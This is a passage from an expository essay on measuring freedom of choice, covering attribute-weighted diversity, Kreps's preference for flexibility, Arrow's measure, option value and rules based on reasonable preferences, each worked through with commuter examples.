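Nehring and Puppe give a similar example with four yes-or-no features and two sets of four options. In both sets, any two options differ in exactly two features. In the first set, every feature is present in some options and absent from others, while in the second set no option has the second feature. The distances between options are therefore the same in both sets, but only the first set offers a choice on every feature. This problem is likely to be common for opportunity sets, because journeys, jobs and homes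 usually differ in several ways at once. Nehring and Puppe also consider lines and hierarchies less natural for measuring opportunity than for some other purposes.

### Counting options and picking the best

The cardinality rule is a special case of the formula. Suppose each option has only one attribute, which no other option has, and all these attributes have a weight of 1. Then v(S) = |S|, and every option is at distance 1 from every other. If the weights differ, the score is a sum of weights, one for each option, as in the rule of Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy.

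At the other extreme, the attributes may form a chain, with each one contained in the next. Then v(S) is the score of the highest-scoring option in S, which is the indirect-utility rule. If a commuter prefers the bicycle to the train and the train to the bus, we can use the attributes "at least as good as the bus", "at least as good as the train" and "at least as good as the bicycle". With a weight of 1 each, the bus scores 1, the train 2 and the bicycle 3, so any set containing the bicycle scores 3.

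Two rules that represent opposite views of freedom therefore share the same formula and differ only in which attributes they count. Most of the argument between those views has to be about which attributes to count and how much weight to give each.

### Where the attributes and weights come from

Bervoets and Gravel object that somebody has to select the relevant attributes and give them weights that mean something as numbers. Different weights can reverse the ranking. If we give the two colours a weight of 3 each and the two kinds of vehicle 0.5 each, the scores in the opening example swap, to 6.5 for the two cars and 4 for the train and the red car.

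The number of possible attributes is a problem. *Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025), a paper on the diversity of answers to a database query, proposes measuring diversity by volume partly to avoid listing exponentially many subsets. Nehring solves the problem by admitting only attributes that fit a pattern. If options lie on a scale, for example, we might allow "takes between 20 and 40 minutes" but not "takes an odd number of minutes". If "cheap" and "quick" are attributes, then "cheap and quick" should also be one, but "cheap or quick" need not be.

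Four yes-or-no features give 16 kinds of option and 65,535 possible attributes. The number of attributes falls to 81 if each attribute can only require, exclude or ignore each feature. If we also assume that the features contribute independently, we need only 12 weights.

These restrictions make the task manageable but do not determine the weights. The formula can also use the attribute "begins with P", which groups the pitcher with the poet, just as it can use "plays baseball".

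Attributes can be weighted by what people want. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) applies the formula to technologies and bases each attribute's weight on consumers' needs and tastes. Weights could also reflect the goals that an option would help someone reach, or the chance that she will want a certain attribute in future.

Nehring and Puppe allow the scores to express either how much diversity there is or how much we value it. They also cite the economist Stefan Baumgärtner, who argues that measuring diversity already requires some value judgement. The opening example supports him to some extent. The cars' colours are facts, but no fact about the cars makes colour one-sixth as important as the kind of vehicle. People who disagree about that ratio could still agree on the ranking, since the set with the train and the red car ranks higher as long as "is a train" weighs more than "is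 blue". Such a measure can be useful even if its exact weights are disputable.

### The diversity of a group's preferences

Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, use attributes to compare the diversity of committees. They represent each member by her ranking of the alternatives, so a committee's diversity is that of its members' rankings. They propose eight lists of attributes and study when adding a member increases diversity, without fixing the attributes' weights.

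Here abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c third. The table compares two committees of two people on four of the eight lists, with a weight of 1 for every attribute.

| Attributes counted | {abc, cba} | {abc, bca} |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a given alternative first | 2 | 2 |
| Ranks one given alternative above another | 6 | 5 |
| Puts a given alternative in a given place | 5 | 6 |
| Has exactly a given ranking | 2 | 2 |

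The members of the first committee disagree about every pair of alternatives, but both put b second. The members of the second committee put no alternative in the same place, but both rank b above c. If we count both pairs and places, the result depends on how much weight we give each.

If only pairwise rankings count as attributes, two people with exactly opposite rankings have every attribute between them, however many alternatives there are, so adding another member cannot make the committee more diverse. This is much the same fault as saying that people have full freedom of speech when only the two most extreme political opinions are allowed.

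The requirement of non-negative weights also excludes some plausible measures. One is the number of Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning those that no other alternative beats in every member's ranking. If the committee is {abc}, only a qualifies, and adding a member with the ranking acb changes nothing. If the committee is {abc, bca}, a and b qualify, and adding the same member makes c qualify too. A member's contribution therefore does not always diminish as the committee grows, and the formula for recovering the weights gives −1 to the attribute "does not rank a last", and likewise for b and c. Ammann and Puppe conclude that this count does not measure diversity. It may still be a good measure of how many outcomes a committee could reasonably defend.

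Their method does not count how many people hold each ranking, which they call a major limitation. Under this method, a committee where 99 people hold the ranking abc and one person holds cba is as diverse as a committee split evenly between the two rankings.

Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, object that this approach requires choosing which features of the rankings to count. They propose taking every possible ranking, counting the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turn it into a ranking in the set, and averaging the results. They then rescale the average so that a single ranking scores 0 and the set of all rankings scores 1. On this measure, {abc, cba} scores about 0.56 and {abc, bca} about 0.44.

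This still involves an implicit choice of attributes. Suppose we count attributes of the form "is within k swaps of ranking u", for every ranking u and every k smaller than the largest possible number of swaps, and weight them equally. A set gains one of these attributes for each swap closer it comes to u, so the total ranks sets exactly as the average distance does. The measure that Faliszewski and colleagues propose is therefore an attribute measure whose list of attributes follows from their decision to measure distance in swaps.

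### Is diversity of attributes the same as freedom?

Bervoets and Gravel think cases like that of the train and the two cars give some reason to measure a person's freedom of choice by the diversity of her options. Whether they are right depends partly on what we mean by diversity. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) start by defining it in terms of how many categories there are, how evenly the members are spread among them, and how much the categories differ. They mention the attribute approach as one of several alternatives.

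Evenness is a poor guide to freedom. If a commuter can take a train or a red car and we offer her eight more identical red cars, her options become less evenly spread, but she can still do everything she could before. The attribute formula correctly leaves her score at 6.5.

Copies could still make other options harder to find if she had no time to look at everything. Nehring and Puppe model this by drawing a fixed number of items at random, with repeats allowed, and taking the expected score of the items drawn. With two draws from a set of one train and one red car, each attribute has a three-in-four chance of appearing, and the expected score is about 4.9. With nine red cars and one train, the train is still in her opportunity set, but the chance of seeing it falls to 19 per cent and the expected score to about 4.0.

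A more serious difference between diversity and freedom of choice arises because a single option can have many attributes. Suppose one diner can order only a dish that is cheap and filling, while another can choose between a cheap snack and an expensive, filling roast. If "cheap" and "filling" are the only attributes that count, with a weight of 1 each, both menus score 2, but the first diner has no choice. We could give all single options the same score by adding one attribute to the snack and a different one to the roast. The second menu would then score 4 and the first still 2. But we would have added those attributes to get the answer we wanted, and they would also raise the score of every other menu that includes the snack or the roast.

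The weights also raise a problem when an option is unusual but terrible, such as Bervoets and Gravel's example of being beheaded at dawn. If weights only reflect how much an option differs from others, adding this one to {train} might well increase the score more than adding a car would. Someone who thinks being beheaded adds nothing to a traveller's freedom can give its attributes a weight of zero, but her reason would be that nobody would want them. Her measure would then depend on what people might want as well as on how their options differ.

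## Keeping options open for unknown future preferences

The preferences people might come to have can be used to rank menus directly, as well as to weight attributes, because people often choose a menu long before they choose an option from it. A pupil who drops chemistry at sixteen rules out pharmacy years before she picks a career. Even if she would choose journalism today, she has an instrumental reason to keep chemistry, because she may want something else by then and a larger menu makes her more likely to get it.

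*On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans 1962, published 1964) is an early statement of the idea. Economists usually modelled a consumer as ranking whole programmes of future consumption once and for all. Koopmans suggested that she instead ranks her present actions together with the opportunities they leave her. He told the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who raised the matter at a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, that he had merely mentioned it at the end of his study. David Kreps supplied axioms for the idea in 1979.

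### Two possible futures

Suppose a commuter has to arrange next year's transport now. She thinks she is equally likely to want to drive to work or to read on the way. If she wants to drive, a car will be worth 10 to her and a train 4. If she wants to read, a car will be worth 2 and a train 8. She will know which she wants before the first journey, so she will take the best option on her menu.

| Menu | If she wants to drive | If she wants to read | Average |
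|---|---|---|---|
| {red car} | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| {train} | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| {red car, blue car} | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| {red car, train} | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| All three | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The blue car adds no value to a menu that already has the red one, because having it would not make her better off in either future. On its own, the train is worth no more than a car, but adding it to the red car raises the menu's value from 6 to 9.

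This ranking violates independence in the way the example of the train and the two cars requires, without anyone having to judge which options are similar or assign a distance between them. Colour doesn't affect the ranking because she will never care about it. If she might care a little, so that a blue car would be worth 10.2 when she wants to drive, adding it to the red car would raise the menu's value by 0.1.

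However, only differences in what she will want count. If a taxi would also be worth 10 in one future and 2 in the other, it duplicates the car. If she will detest trains in both futures, a train adds nothing to her menu, although most people would think a train and a car give her a wider choice than two cars.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asks which rankings of menus could belong to someone who is unsure what she will want. He assumes that the ranking is an ordering and adds two axioms. One is the preference for flexibility in his title: if A contains B, then A ≽ B. The other is that, for all menus A, B and C,

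if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C.

If adding the options in B to a set A does not make A more valuable, adding them to a larger set that contains A does not either. B adds no value to A only if, in every possible future, A contains an option at least as good as any in B, and the larger set still contains that option.

For a finite X, an ordering satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a finite set S of states and a utility U(x, s) for each option in each state such that

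A ≽ B if and only if Σ max U(x, s) over x in A ≥ Σ max U(x, s) over x in B,

where both sums run over all the states s in S. Each state is a possible future. The commuter has two, and U already includes their probabilities, so the car has utilities of 5 and 1 and the train 2 and 4. Her menu of a car and a train is worth 5 + 4 = 9.

With only one state, this is the indirect-utility rule. The commuter violates extension robustness, the axiom behind that rule, because the red car alone is at least as good as the train alone, but having both options is better than having only the red car.

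We can also use Kreps's axioms to ask whether any future wants would justify the rules for measuring diversity. No future wants could justify counting groups of similar buses, because under that rule the 8.00 bus adds nothing to {8.05} but adds something to {8.05, 8.10}, which the axioms rule out. Ranking sets of political opinions by their range is consistent with the axioms, but it treats the two extremes as equal to all eleven positions. This requires the strange assumption that, whatever happens, a citizen will find one of the extremes at least as good as every moderate position.

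### A proof by way of attributes

Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using conjugate Moebius inversion, the formula that recovers the weights of attributes. The proof here uses the same idea. It is easy to check that the sum satisfies the axioms, so we only need to construct states for an ordering that satisfies them.

A menu is full if adding any further option would raise its rank. We can make any menu A full by adding every option that would not change its rank on its own. By Kreps's second axiom, adding these options together does not change the rank either, so the full menu ties with A. The same axiom implies that any full menu containing A also contains every option we added.

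For each full menu K other than X, we create a state in which the options in K are worth 0 and all other options are worth the same positive amount, λ_K. In that state, a menu A is worth λ_K, or 0 if all its options are in K. A's total value across these states is therefore lower than X's by the sum of λ_K over the full menus other than X that contain A. This difference is the same for A and its filled-up version, so we only have to choose the λ_K so that the differences for full menus match their ranks.

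We set the amounts by working down the ranking from the best full menus to the worst. Every full menu that strictly contains K ranks above K, so we have already set its amount when we reach K. We can then choose λ_K to give K any total loss greater than the sum of the amounts set for all higher-ranked menus. If we give tied menus the same loss, a lower rank always means a larger loss, and the sum reproduces the ordering.

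Each state in this construction is an attribute, "is outside K", with a weight of λ_K. The commuter's values, for instance, are the same as those from three attributes with a weight of 3 each: one that every option has, one that only cars have and one that only the train has. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, emphasises that flexibility and diversity are formally equivalent but require different information. Measuring diversity requires judging which attributes matter to a person's freedom, while measuring flexibility requires knowing what people are likely to want.

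### Can we tell what she expects to want?

Kreps's states need not match anything a person has in mind, because different sets of states can produce the same ranking. Suppose one commuter is sure that a bicycle will be worth 2 to her, a train 1 and a bus 0. Another is unsure which of two states she will be in. In the first, the bicycle is worth 1 to her and the other options are worth 0. In the second, the bicycle and the train are each worth 1 and the bus is worth 0. Adding up the value of the best available option in each state, she values any menu with a bicycle at 2 and any other menu with a train at 1. The first commuter values these menus the same way, so you can't tell from their rankings which of them is uncertain.

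In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) obtain uniqueness results by adding lotteries to the choice set. Suppose both commuters are offered a menu consisting of the train and a coin toss between the bicycle and the bus. The toss and the train are each worth 1 to the commuter who is sure, so the menu is worth 1. The other commuter would take the toss if only the bicycle mattered, with an expected value of ½, and otherwise the train, with a value of 1. Adding these values makes the menu worth 1½ to her, so lotteries distinguish the two commuters.

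Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, which Kreps's first axiom excludes. For example, a commuter who has resolved to cycle may be glad to have no car available on a wet morning.

Probability is also hard to separate from strength of preference. In one future, with a probability of ½, a car is worth 10 and a train 4. In another, with a probability of ¼, they are worth 20 and 8. Both futures add the same amount to the value of any given menu. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) adds observable circumstances, such as the weather, on which both the menu and the probability of each taste can depend. Since the tastes stay the same across circumstances, changes in how much a person values a menu can reveal changes in what they expect to want.

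### Option value and irreversible choices

The commuter can expect 9 if she keeps both options open, but at most 6 if she commits to one form of transport immediately. The difference of 3 is her option value, the expected gain from keeping the choice open until she knows more. It is also the most she should give up to delay the decision.

Option value depends on people learning their preferences before they choose. Foster, who traces the notion to a 1964 article by Burton Weisbrod, considers the case where they learn them only afterward. The commuter would then have to pick a car or a train without knowing which they would prefer, and having both on the menu would be worth 6, the same as having only one.

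In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar result about irreversible investment. Suppose a council can build on a wood now or wait a year. The buildings would be worth 6. The wood will be worth either 10 or 0 to nearby residents, with equal probability, and the council will find out which within the year. On average the wood is worth 5, so a council that treats the average as certain will build at once.

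If the council waits, it can keep the wood if it turns out to be worth 10 and build, for a value of 6, if the wood turns out to be worth 0. The average is (10 + 6)/2 = 8. Building now yields 6, so waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 2. This holds even if the council does not dislike risk, because it can fell the wood next year but cannot put it back. If the wood could be restored for free, building now would leave the same options open.

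This argument supports waiting only if the council will learn something by waiting. If it could find out how much people value the area only by building a few houses there, leaving the whole wood alone would keep every option open but wouldn't help the council choose.

### Arrow's measure of freedom

Arrow proposed in 1995 to measure freedom itself in this way. In Foster's account, he takes a list of possible preferences, represents each by a utility function uⱼ and assigns it a probability pⱼ. A menu's freedom is then

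U(A) = Σ pⱼ · max uⱼ(x), with the maximum taken over x in A.

Arrow held that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". He also wanted a complete ordering, because he thought the concept would have no operational meaning without one.

Under this measure, the indirect-utility rule is correct when one preference ordering has a probability of 1. Foster shows that the cardinality rule is correct at the other extreme, when every ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. With three options in X, menus of one, two and three options have expected utilities of 2, 2⅔ and 3. Counting options therefore suits someone who knows nothing about what people might want.

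That assumption explains why the cardinality rule gives the wrong result for the cars. If all six orderings of a red car, a blue car and a train are equally likely, the train comes between the cars in two of them. Hardly any traveller would rank a train between two cars that differ only in colour.

Even when we know something about what people will want, we still need probabilities and utilities to rank menus, and the ranking can depend on both. The menus {car} and {train} tie at 6 if the commuter is equally likely to want to drive and to read. If she has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to drive, the car is worth 6.8 and the train 5.6. Foster points out that one menu ranks at least as high as another for all probabilities exactly when its best option is at least as good as the other's in every possible future. {car, train} passes this test against {car}, but neither {car} nor {train} passes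 it against the other.

In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision* (1987), the philosopher Patrick Suppes argues that in many situations it is reasonable to maximise later freedom of choice instead of expected utility. He was deeply sceptical of utility functions so all-encompassing that they would include the value of later freedom. Arrow himself later gave the flexibility interpretation only mild support in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006).

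### Counting outcomes that someone might tell apart

Basteck and Lojkine use possible preferences without requiring utilities. They list the preference orderings a person might have, treat two outcomes as one if she would be indifferent between them under every ordering on the list, and count the resulting outcomes. If a commuter would not care about colour under any of these orderings, a red car and an otherwise identical blue car count as one outcome.

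This removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. If even one ordering on the list places red above blue, the two cars count as two outcomes and tie with a car and a train. Expected utility handles this case better, since a slight preference for red adds only slightly to the set's value.

One argument for ranking menus by their number of options treats a person's future preferences as random, with every strict ordering of the outcomes equally likely. Suppose there are five outcomes and her menu contains two of them. The chance that her favourite is missing is 3/5, and the chance that her top two are both missing is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. The same calculation works for menus of other sizes.

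| Chance of getting | Menu of two | Menu of three |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| One of her top two | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| One of her top three | 9/10 | 1 |
| One of her top four | 1 | 1 |

The larger menu does at least as well on every line, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Basteck and Lojkine prove that this holds for any two menu sizes and that the converse is also true. A menu that does at least as well as another on every line has at least as high a chance of containing the favourite outcome. That chance is the menu's size divided by the number of outcomes, so the menu must be at least as large as the other.

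Counting therefore has a clear meaning in terms of welfare, but this relies on the same assumption of complete ignorance about preferences. The theorem doesn't justify counting outcomes equally when some are much more likely than others to be someone's favourite.

### When people's choices affect one another

The same framework covers votes and other procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences and each person's menu depends on what everyone else reports. In a three-person majority vote between two alternatives, if two people vote at random, the third person's vote decides the result half the time. Her menu therefore has two options half the time and one otherwise, so its expected size is 1½. If her own preference is random too, her chance of getting her favourite is this expected size divided by the two possible outcomes, or 3/4.

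Basteck and Lojkine also compare whole procedures without using probabilities. Suppose any outcome could be someone's sole favourite. Then one procedure gives a person a result at least as good as a second procedure does, whatever everyone prefers, if and only if her menu under the first always contains her menu under the second. A larger menu cannot hurt her, because she gets the best outcome on it. Conversely, if the second procedure sometimes offers her an outcome z that the first does not, then in such a case she would do worse under the first if z were her sole favourite.

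Making a procedure better for some people and worse for nobody, whatever their preferences, therefore means adding options to some menus without removing any. For example, a committee might replace a rule that always imposes plan a with one that adopts plan b whenever no member prefers a. Each member's menu then gains b when everyone else accepts b, and otherwise stays the same.

A person's choice can also affect what others get, and Basteck and Lojkine distinguish this power over others from her freedom. Suppose three colleagues take turns, in a fixed order, picking one item each from a car, a bicycle and a rail pass. The first has three options, the second two and the third one. If the other two both like the car best and the rail pass least, the first colleague's choice determines whether the second gets the car or the bicycle.

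With four or more people, spreading freedom conflicts with limiting each person's power over what others receive. If a procedure is efficient and no group can manipulate it by misreporting preferences, it cannot both give each person an unrestricted menu in some circumstances and prevent anyone from ever having more than two possible effects on what another person gets. If people start with one item each and trade in cycles, each person can sometimes choose freely, but one person can sometimes determine which of all the items another receives. Choosing in a fixed order limits that power, but it settles in advance who will have the most freedom.

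Most everyday sharing does not follow such a procedure. Sher considers a bicycle that belongs to a whole community and is unavailable a third of the time. A sole owner could go anywhere he liked, but someone who shares the bicycle has only a two-in-three chance of reaching any place he chooses. Some people keep it in their rooms in case they want it later, which keeps their own options open but reduces everyone else's. If they did not, the bicycle would be unavailable only a sixth of the time.

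### Someone who knows what she wants

If the commuter were certain that she would want to drive, {car, train} and {car} would both be worth 10, so on the instrumental view the train would add nothing.

One reply is that she may know what she wants but not whether she can get it. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* derives the value of flexibility from uncertainty about which options will still be available at the time of choice. Suppose a train will certainly be worth 10 to her and a car 6, but the train runs on only four days out of five. The train alone is worth 8, and with a car in reserve the menu is worth 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the reserve is instead a second, identical train that is cancelled independently of the first, the menu is worth 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. So duplicates can add value, and here an identical train adds more than a car.

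This reply covers many ordinary cases, but it still values an option only if the option has some chance of being useful. Sher describes Ann, who would never criticise the government because she feels she should be loyal to it no matter what. A law forbidding her to criticise it would remove an option with no instrumental value to her, yet many people would say it made her less free. Sher therefore adds to a menu's option value an "access value", which does not depend on whether the person will ever use the access.

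The same difficulty arises when a person's wants are uncertain. Suppose an employer can always tell whether the commuter wants to drive or read, and sends her a car or a train ticket without asking. Her expected utility is 9, the same as if she had both options on her menu, but she never makes a choice. If the employer guessed wrong one time in ten, her expected utility would be 8.4, so choosing for herself would add 0.6. That is a good reason to let her choose, but only if she knows her wants better than the employer does.

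Arrow's measure can also rank a menu with only one option above a menu that offers a choice. If a helicopter would be worth 12 in both futures, {helicopter} ranks above {car, train}, which is worth 9. The commuter might well prefer the helicopter, but it does not give her more freedom of choice. Measuring freedom by option value alone, which is the value of the menu minus the value of its best single option, would reverse this ranking, with the car and the train scoring 3 and the helicopter 0. But adding the helicopter to the car and the train would then lower their score from 3 to 0, even though the commuter would keep both of her original options.

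Arrow's number is therefore better as a measure of how useful a menu is to someone unsure what she will want than as a measure of her freedom. We can use it to explain why she should give something up to keep some options open and which ones matter most, but not why Ann is less free under the law or why the employer's perfect guesses are no substitute for choosing.

Possible preferences could still help measure freedom if they included ones a person might have had, however unlikely she is to acquire them. Basteck and Lojkine take this approach when they vary a person's own preferences to find her menu. If Ann's list of possible preferences includes a wish to criticise the government, the law removes something from her menu, whatever she actually wants. But somebody has to decide which preferences to include. Ann loses nothing if the list contains only those she is likely to have, but if it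 contains every conceivable preference, being beheaded at dawn counts for as much as any other option.

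## Counting only options that someone could reasonably choose

If we counted only the options that a reasonable person might choose, being beheaded at dawn would add nothing to a menu, but permission to criticise the government would still add something, even for Ann. This approach starts from Sen's argument (1990, 1991) that we cannot judge how free people are without asking what they value. Romero-Medina (1998) sums up the idea in *More On Preference and Freedom* by saying that a person has effective freedom if she has access to options she regards as valuable.

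That is why Sen used his example of hopping home to argue against indifference between no-choice situations. Romero-Medina adds a case in which one person has to read a telephone directory and another has to read a book that someone might have chosen from all the books ever written. Neither has a choice, but anyone who wants something to read would hardly count a directory as a book, so Romero-Medina likens the first person's menu to an empty one.

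However, a better option doesn't always bring more freedom. Cote (2021) argues in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that if it did, someone with one excellent option would have more freedom of choice than someone with one mediocre option, although neither has a choice. A more cautious approach uses value only to decide whether an option counts.

### Best on at least one reasonable ordering

Jones and Sugden had already proposed a test of this kind in 1982. As Cote explains it, we set aside what we know about the particular chooser and ask what someone in her position might want, given what people are generally like. An option fails if no reasonable person in that position could prefer it to the alternatives. A reasonable preference must make sense to other people as well as be consistent. Someone who always minds pain more on Tuesdays than on Wednesdays may be consistent, but does not meet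 this standard.

Jones and Sugden did not build a ranking on their test. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, did. They start with a list of reasonable preferences, meaning the orderings that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might hold. Let max(A) be the set of options in A that are best in A on at least one of these orderings. Then

A ≽ B if and only if |max(A)| ≥ |max(B)|.

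Suppose there are three reasonable ways to rank a commuter's options.

| What matters most | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read | train | bus | bicycle |
| Exercise | bicycle | train | bus |
| Money | bicycle | bus | train |

With all three options available, no reasonable person would take the bus. So max({train, bus, bicycle}) is {train, bicycle}, and the full menu scores 2, the same as {train, bicycle}. But the bus counts in {train, bus}, because someone short of money would take it if the bicycle were not available.

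This dependence on the rest of the menu has odd effects. Since {train, bus} also scores 2, a commuter with all three options who loses her bicycle is exactly as free as before by this measure, even though the bicycle comes first on two of the three orderings. Cote points out a worse effect, which is that adding a good option can lower the score. Suppose the commuter keeps her bicycle and her employer adds a helicopter that every reasonable person would prefer to the other three options. The helicopter is now the only option that is ever best, so her score falls from 2 to 1, the same as for someone who can only take the bus. Cote grants that an obvious best option may make choosing less interesting, but denies that a valuable new opportunity can make anyone less free.

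The rule also answers only half of Sen's complaint. As he wanted, being allowed to hop home adds no freedom for someone who is already allowed to walk. But the rule still ranks {hop} and {walk} equally, because the only option in a menu is always the best one in it.

Pattanaik and Xu's second rule deals with all these cases. To compare A and B, we leave out any option in A that no reasonable person would choose if it were added to B, and any option in B that no reasonable person would choose if it were added to A. We then count the remaining options in max(A) and max(B). Under this rule, {walk} beats {hop} by 1 to 0, the menu with the helicopter beats the one without it by 1 to 0, and losing the bicycle lowers the commuter's count from 2 to 1.

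Romero-Medina objects to both rules. Suppose the only possible options are life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair. Every reasonable person would choose prison, but reasonable people might differ about the other three. Both rules rank a menu of all three executions above a menu of any two of them. Under the first rule, the three executions even rank above {prison, hanging}, which scores only 1.

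Romero-Medina's remedy is to count an option only if it would be best for some reasonable person choosing from everything in X. Every menu of executions then scores 0, and adding an option can no longer lower a menu's score, because the options that count are fixed in advance. The drawback is that a menu's score now depends on options outside the menu. If every child agrees that one toy is the best possible Christmas present, a menu of all the other toys in the shop scores 0. Romero-Medina thinks such agreement is rare, and suggests that when it occurs, we can remove the favourites from every ordering and count again. That would let us compare two countries that both lack a free press but differ in which censored newspapers people can buy. But it would also rank three executions above two again, because all three count once prison is removed.

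### Deriving the viewpoints from the ranking

All these rules require someone to supply the list of reasonable preferences. In *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, Nehring and Puppe (1999) instead start with a ranking of menus and ask when it could have come from such a list.

They rank two menus only when one contains the other, so they never weigh losing one option against gaining another. Besides transitivity, they assume what amount to Kreps's two axioms for preference for flexibility. They then use his theorem to show that every such ranking comes from a set of viewpoints, each an ordering of the options. The larger of two menus is strictly better exactly when, from at least one viewpoint, its best option beats everything in the smaller one.

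The helicopter example shows that Pattanaik and Xu's first rule violates the axiom that adding options never makes a menu worse, so no set of viewpoints could produce the rule in this way.

Kreps took the orderings to be tastes that a person might turn out to have. Nehring and Puppe allow any reasonable ordering, even one that the person has no chance of adopting, so Ann's menu can lose value when the law forbids criticism that she would never make. They also suggest a formal difference between the two readings. If it is reasonable to judge jobs purely by pay and also reasonable to judge them purely by free time, it is presumably reasonable to give some weight to each. This condition, which they call "closedness under compromise", is much less natural for predictions of taste, since someone may be sure that she will end up caring only about pay or only about free time, without knowing which.

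### Essential options

In 1996 Puppe had proposed a way to discuss which options matter without mentioning preferences at all. An option x is essential in A if removing it reduces freedom, that is, if A ≻ A \ {x}. Write E(A) for the set of essential options in A. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, assume that every menu has at least one essential option, and that an option essential in a menu is also essential in any smaller menu that still contains it. They compare any two menus by the rule

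A ≽ B if and only if |E(A ∪ B) ∩ A| ≥ |E(A ∪ B) ∩ B|.

We combine the two menus, find the essential options in the combined menu, and count how many of them each original menu contains. If the essential options are those that are best on at least one reasonable ordering, {walk} again ranks above {hop}, and the commuter again loses freedom by giving up her bicycle.

Four further axioms single out this rule.

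- If none of the essential options in A ∪ B is in B, then A ≻ B.
- If A and B play exactly symmetrical parts in determining which options are essential, they tie.
- If A ≽ B, and every option in A ∪ B ∪ {x} is essential there, then adding x to A makes A strictly better than B.
- Options that are inessential in the combined menu do not affect the ranking.

The proof begins by deleting the inessential options from both menus, which the last axiom allows. If equal numbers remain, the menus tie by symmetry. If more remain in A, we match as many as we can with those in B and add the rest one at a time, and each addition puts A further ahead. The first axiom covers the case where nothing remains in B.

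When every option is essential in every menu, the rule compares |A| with |B|, so it becomes the cardinality rule. When every menu has exactly one essential option, it becomes the indirect-utility rule for some ordering of the options.

The rule resembles Pattanaik and Xu's second rule, from 1998, but can rank two menus in the opposite order. Puppe and Xu give an example with the menus {x, y, z} and {a, b} and four reasonable orderings, written from best to worst: xabyz, xyzba, azybx and byxza. Only x, a and b are best in the combined menu under any of these orderings, so {a, b} ranks higher, by 2 options to 1. Under the 1998 rule, y and z also count, because each would be best under some ordering if it alone were added to {a, b}. {x, y, z} therefore ranks higher, by 3 options to 2.

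### Why the ranking can go round in circles

Puppe and Xu's theorem does not assume transitivity, and their rule is often not transitive. Suppose a commuter's possible options are a train, a bicycle, a new car and three old cars. One old car has no heater, one has no radio and one has no air conditioning, and reasonable drivers disagree about which fault is worst. The new car has all three features, so it ranks above the old cars in every reasonable ordering. Some reasonable people would prefer the train to any car, and others would prefer the bicycle.

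- The three old cars beat {train, bicycle} by 3 to 2, since all five options are essential when the new car is absent.
- {train, bicycle} beats {new car} by 2 to 1.
- {new car} beats the three old cars by 1 to 0, since nobody wants an old car when the new one is available.

This is Puppe and Xu's example of a cycle, with vehicles in place of letters. Pattanaik and Xu's second rule gives the same cycle.

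Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if any two options that are both essential in one menu are either both essential or both inessential in every larger menu. The old car without a radio and the train violate this condition, because adding the new car makes the old car inessential but not the train. The condition holds only when the essential options in each menu are those that rank first, including ties, in a single ordering.

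That ordering need not be anybody's preference. If every strict ordering counts as reasonable, every option is essential, and the single ordering ranks all options as equal. But there is little room for the reasonable disagreement that motivated the approach between this case and that of one preference ordering without ties. A better option must make either all its rivals inessential or none of them. Puppe and Xu say this gives their results an "impossibility flavor", and conclude that a ranking of freedom may need more information than which options are essential.

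The rule needs information about similarity. Suppose some reasonable people prefer cars to trains, others prefer trains to cars, and nobody cares about colour. A red car and a blue car are both best for people who prefer cars, so {red car, blue car} scores 2 and ties with {train, red car}. We could require an essential option to be uniquely best, as Nehring and Puppe do, but then {red car, blue car} would have no essential options, because losing either car would leave the other. Puppe and Xu's assumptions rule this out. They attribute their rule's failure to account for similarity mainly to the axiom that inessential options never affect the ranking. Counting only reasonable options therefore answers Sen's objection to the cardinality rule but not the objection about the two cars.

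### Bob stops wanting to be a doctor

People can form adaptive preferences, downgrading an option because they can't have it. This is a problem for simply asking a person what she wants instead of arguing about what is reasonable. Costella gives the example of Bob, who can be a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government then bans all medical schools, and Bob gets used to the idea and comes to prefer farming.

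Costella applies Puppe and Xu's rule to Bob's two menus, counting an option as essential if it is his favourite. By his original preferences, only medicine is essential in the combined menu, so {doctor, farmer} ranks above {farmer}, with one essential option to none. By his new preferences, only farming is essential, and both menus contain it, so they tie. The rule therefore seems to imply that Bob undid the ban's harm to his freedom by changing his mind, which hardly anyone would accept.

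Judging options by reasonable preferences avoids this result, since a reasonable person might still want to be a doctor. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. We could appeal to an objective standard, to what Bob may want later, or to what enough people in his society want, and these standards can count different preferences as reasonable. Costella sees little prospect of agreement on any of them.

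In 2019 the philosopher Constanze Binder proposed a procedure that uses the person's own deeper values, or identities, instead of a shared standard. One option ranks above another only if none of these values places it lower, and any complete ordering consistent with this partial ranking is reasonable for that person. Suppose Bob cares about healing people, which favours medicine, and about working outdoors, which favours farming. He could reasonably rank either career first, so both are essential in {doctor, farmer}, and the ban reduces his score from 2 to 1 whatever he now says he wants.

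Costella objects that Binder's procedure requires too much knowledge. Bob may not know how every career ranks on each of his values, and an outsider would find this even harder to learn.

### Options we express ourselves by rejecting

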